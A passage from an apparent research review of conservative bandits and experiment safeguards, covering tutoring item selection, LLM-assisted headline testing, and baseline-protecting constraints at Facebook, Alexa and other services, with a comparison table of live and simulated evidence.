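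Schmucker and colleagues studied a system that chose help uniformly at random, rather than using a bandit that adapted as it ran. From August 2022 to May 2023, first in biology and then in five other courses, the system made more than 23.8 million of these choices for about a million students. The researchers then estimated the effect of 43,355 items on 10,210 questions and chose one item for each question.

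Their goal was a weighted average of success on the second attempt (40%) and estimated ability over the whole session (60%). Ability is a noisy measure, so the item with the best observed average was often ahead only by chance. For each question, they therefore chose the item with the best second-attempt results unless the top item on the combined measure was significantly better on that measure. Second-attempt success thus served as a fast proxy where the slower outcome was too uncertain, which was reasonable here because the two measures were positively correlated.

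They then compared the chosen items with randomly selected ones in a live test of over 166,000 practice sessions. A session succeeded if the student reached ten correct answers.

| Course | Second attempts correct: random choice | Second attempts correct: learned choice | Successful sessions: random choice | Successful sessions: learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 58.5% | 68.3% | 67.6% | 71.2% |
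| Life science | 55.9% | 64.2% | 60.8% | 65.1% |
| Physical science | 55.2% | 62.6% | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| Earth science | 59.3% | 65.8% | 44.1% | 47.6% |
| Chemistry | 54.7% | 59.2% | 58.1% | 60.4% |
| Physics | 52.8% | 56.8% | 47.5% | 48.6% |

The gains in second attempts are clear in every course, but the gain in successful physics sessions is small enough to be chance. These gains were measured against a random choice among the experts' items, and an expert would presumably choose better than that. The closest comparison with an expert's rule was an offline test against always showing the lesson paragraph. On 1,175 biology questions, the learned choice raised the success rate of second attempts from 61.5% to 67.3%, but the rate of successful sessions only from 83.7% to 84.0%.

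The study also doesn't measure how much students lost during the random phase compared with what teachers would have shown them. Comparing random choice with the learned policy gives a rough upper figure. In the biology data, the learned policy did about 11 percentage points better on second attempts across 3.27 million instances of help, so random choice led to something like 370,000 fewer correct second attempts. Some of this loss was unavoidable, since nobody knew the best items beforehand.

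The live test also doesn't show that each chosen item was the best one for its question. It tested thousands of choices together, so many could be ties or mistakes while the average still improved. Schmucker and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate, at 20%, only when they looked for items whose effects varied between students.

That analysis found little to gain from personalization. The researchers tested 7,458 items to see whether some students would do better with an item other than the best one overall. Using features such as ability and response time, they found a significant improvement in second attempts for three items and in estimated ability for one. The effects of many more items varied with students' ability, but rarely by enough to change which item was best. Most of the questions tested recall, and Schmucker and colleagues note that personalization might matter more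 for questions that require deeper understanding. Still, the result suggests an operator should check whether a single good default is enough before adding the assumptions a contextual bandit needs.

### Headlines

News sites test human-written alternatives more often than almost anyone, but there is less evidence on protecting readers from weak headlines than the number of tests suggests. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) used 17,681 of Upworthy's tests of editor-written headlines to examine whether a language model could predict which headline would get the most clicks. GPT-4 picked the winner in about 38% of tests, and a smaller model fine-tuned on past tests did so in 47%, so neither could replace a live test.

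LOLA uses the predictions as a starting point for an upper-confidence-bound bandit. It treats each one as if it came from 1,000 earlier showings and calculates two upper bounds on a headline's click rate:

- U₁ = observed click rate + 0.08 × √(ln t / n)
- U₂ = (clicks + 1,000 × predicted rate) / (n + 1,000) + 0.08 × √(ln t / (n + 1,000))

Here n is the number of times LOLA has shown the headline, and t is the total for all headlines. LOLA scores each headline by the lower of its two bounds and shows the one with the highest score.

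Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 3% for a headline whose true rate is 1%. After 800 showings across all headlines, this one has been shown 200 times and clicked twice. U₂ is still about 3.3%, because the 1,000 imaginary showings outweigh the real ones. U₁ is lower, at about 2.5%, so LOLA uses U₁ and abandons the headline sooner. This rule protects readers from headlines that the model overrates, but it doesn't help good headlines that the model underrates. If the human-written default is one of these, it may get very little traffic.

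In simulations, LOLA got more clicks than the alternatives, except when there was too little traffic to improve on the predictions.

| Showings per headline | Gain over an ordinary bandit | Gain over the model alone | Gain over an A/B test followed by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.0% | 0.1% | 8.7% |
| 200 | 5.0% | 1.8% | 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 5.0% | 5.1% |

Ye and colleagues tested LOLA in a simulation that generated clicks from each headline's observed click rate in the original test, so no reader saw a headline that LOLA chose. They consider those rates precise enough, but the average headline had only about 48 clicks, which gives its rate a standard error of about 14% of its value. This sampling error makes click rates vary more among the simulated headlines than among the real ones, so finding the best headline probably brings a larger reward in the simulation than it would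 on a live site. The eBay and Yahoo studies described earlier also replayed or simulated results from past experiments.

Chartbeat's *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* reports live results from the headline-testing tool the company sells, which can suggest AI-written headlines. In tests from January to June 2025 that included AI-written headlines, those headlines won 27% of the time and the original ones 26%. Winning AI-assisted headlines raised click rates by an average of 55%, compared with 50% for winners in tests without AI.

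A difference of one percentage point in win rates is hardly evidence that either kind of headline is better. If newsrooms often test several AI suggestions against one original, a single suggestion wins less often than the original does. Chartbeat also found that clicks rose by an average of 32% across all AI-assisted tests and 6% across the others, which it interprets as a benefit of using AI. But nobody assigned stories to the two groups at random. Editors may have asked for suggestions when they were unhappy with the original headline, or the newsrooms that use AI may simply test more varied headlines. Users also mark AI headlines themselves, so some are probably in the wrong group.

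### Conservative constraints on real users

In 2018, Katariya and colleagues wrote that bandits were not widely used in production and that most companies kept a well-tuned static recommender and tried new policies on a small percentage of traffic. Bandits are now common, but there appears to be no published live trial of a conservative bandit that protects a human-written default in a recommender. Companies may run such systems without describing them publicly. The two closest published cases involve protecting an existing policy in other kinds of service.

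#### Video uploads at Facebook

Daulton, Singh and colleagues (2019) used a bandit to choose the quality at which Facebook uploads a user's video (*Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints*). Higher quality makes an upload slower and more likely to fail. They required each upload's chance of success to be at least (1 − α) times its chance under the production policy.

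This is a stagewise constraint on reliability rather than reward. Daulton and colleagues chose it so that reliable uploads of low-quality videos couldn't offset additional failures among high-quality ones. In a synthetic test, a method with a cumulative constraint broke the per-round limit more than 40% of the time at the larger values of α.

The algorithm samples one model of upload success from the current posterior, rules out the qualities that fail the constraint in that model, and picks the best of the rest. It doesn't use a lower confidence bound, so an optimistic sample can let through a quality that is too risky. In the synthetic test, a stricter method with confidence bounds always satisfied the constraint but hardly ever departed from the baseline.

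The researchers then ran A/B tests on real uploads to find good values for α and the rewards. Every version of ordinary Thompson sampling they tried made uploads less reliable, while many versions with the constraint improved both quality and reliability. This is good evidence that a constraint can help on a live service, but the researchers learned which settings were harmful by running them on real users. Any operator who adjusts α this way should include the losses from those tests when measuring the harm from exploration.

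#### Routing requests in Alexa

Kachuee, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, worked on the part of Amazon's Alexa that decides which app should handle a spoken request. Their system combines two models. One copies the existing policy, and the other tries to maximise user satisfaction. For each type of request, the system measures how often the second model agrees with the existing policy. If the agreement is κ and the required minimum is m, the copying model handles a share of requests equal to

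(m − κ) / (1 − κ),

or none if κ is already at least m. With 70% agreement and a minimum of 90%, the copying model handles two-thirds of requests. The combined agreement is then 2/3 + 1/3 × 70% = 90%.

Kachuee and colleagues required 90% agreement with the baseline for every type of request in a live A/B test with about 6 million customers. They released four models, one a week. The combined policies agreed with the baseline about 98% of the time overall, and satisfaction generally rose from one release to the next. Before each release, an off-policy estimate had to fall within limits set by experts. If it didn't, the release would have stopped until a person had investigated. The estimate for the fourth model was slightly lower than for the third but still within the limits, so the team released the model, and live satisfaction fell as predicted.

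A minimum rate of agreement is much easier to enforce than a minimum reward, because the operator can calculate it from the log before any user sees the new policy. But it limits how many decisions change, not how bad the changes are. With 90% agreement, satisfaction could fall by up to ten percentage points if every changed decision failed. As with a negative margin, small declines within the release limits could add up over many updates, but this test compared every model with the original baseline.

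In a follow-up, *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, Kachuee and Lee (2022) built such limits into the training and varied them by subject. One set of limits required at least 99% agreement for shopping and home automation but only 90% for music. They tested this method only on logged data. An operator could similarly protect a medically reviewed reminder more strictly than a marketing email.

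### What operators use instead

In other systems, the main protection for real users is a live test before a new policy becomes the default. *Contextual Bandit Applications in Customer Support Bot* (2021) describes several such tests for Microsoft's virtual agent. Each compared a new policy with the one in production, and the results decided whether the new policy replaced it as the default. The live tests also measured effects that the offline estimates had missed. For example, one group of policies had learned only from users who answered a survey, while the live test included all users.

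In their second push-notification test, Lee, Dash and colleagues assigned 10% of users at random among the five messages. The random assignment provided clean data for comparing rewards, but it didn't protect a trusted default.

In an A/B test, sharing a model between the two groups can hide the benefit of exploring, as can sharing a stock of videos. *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System* (2023) therefore proposes training a separate model on each group's data. This problem doesn't arise when the control group gets a fixed human-written message, because data from the test doesn't change the message.

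Other safeguards limit harm without a statistical guarantee. *AgentX* (2026) describes an industrial recommender in which AI agents propose and launch experiments. The agents may change only approved settings, each experiment gets its own users, and the system halts a rollout if monitoring detects instability. Many companies also release changes in stages, but according to *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023), their guidelines are often improvised and hard to turn into an exact schedule. The paper proposes a harm budget for the whole release that changes as results come in, much like the exploration budget of a conservative bandit.

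#### Controlling false promotions

There also appears to be no published live trial of false discovery control for promotions in a recommender. The closest work is Schultzberg's analysis, which applied different corrections to existing results from 1,296 experiments at Spotify. Methods that control the false discovery rate would have approved more changes than stricter methods. Schultzberg attributes this mainly to their more permissive target, so the extra approvals aren't necessarily real improvements. Nobody knows which changes helped, so the data can't show how many false promotions each method would have prevented.

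In the same experiments, the correlation between metrics within an experiment was close to zero, with a mean of 0.09. At Spotify at least, correlation would therefore do little to reduce the loss of power from each additional guardrail.

### Live and simulated evidence compared

Live experiments support the claims that machine-written candidates can beat human-written messages by a wide margin, but that most don't. They also support the claim that using data to choose among expert-written options works better than choosing at random. The Facebook and Alexa tests show that limits set relative to an existing policy can work on a large service.

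Only proofs and simulations support the claims that conservative bandits keep total reward within a set tolerance while they learn, that changing one item at a time protects users who see a list, and that online false discovery control works for a series of bandit experiments. Many of these simulations used real ratings or clicks, which makes the differences between options more realistic. But the simulated users changed their habits, got tired of messages or left only if the experimenters programmed them to.

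| Study | Baseline | Protection used | Live or simulated | Harm measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, Meta messages | Three to ten human-written messages | Human review, Thompson sampling | Live, but regret simulated | Lost opens and other engagement |
| Schmucker and colleagues, tutoring | Random choice among experts' items | Offline selection, then an A/B test | Live | Failed second attempts and sessions |
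| Chartbeat, headlines | Original headlines | Headline tests | Live, groups not randomized | Lost clicks and engagement |
| Lee, Dash and colleagues, push messages | Five messages, no trusted default | Offline check of the reward | Live | Lost conversions |
| Daulton and colleagues, video uploads | Production policy | Stagewise constraint on reliability | Live | Failed uploads |
| Kachuee and colleagues, Alexa | Existing routing policy | Minimum agreement, offline limits | Live | Lower user satisfaction |
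| *Contextual Bandit Applications in Customer Support Bot* | Production policy | A/B test before promotion | Live | Decline in several performance measures |
| Schultzberg, Spotify | Existing product | Guardrails and corrections for many tests | Reanalysis of live experiments | None directly; counts approved changes |
| Kachuee and Lee, Alexa | Existing routing policy | Agreement limits by subject | Logged data | Excess changes, lower estimated reward |
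| Ye and colleagues, Upworthy | Editors' headlines | Lower of two confidence bounds | Simulated from real click rates | Lost clicks |
| *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* | Fixed default option | Cumulative constraint | Simulated, partly from real ratings | Regret, broken constraints |
| Katariya and colleagues, films | Default list | One new item per list | Simulated from real ratings | Regret, broken constraints |
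| Kiyohara and colleagues, new items | Logging policy | Lower bound before each release | Simulated from public data | Reward below the tolerance |
| Yang and colleagues, captions | Default option | Online false discovery control | Simulated, partly from real ratings | False promotions |
| Sandoval and colleagues, Upworthy | Control headline | Online false discovery control | Simulated from real tests | False promotions |
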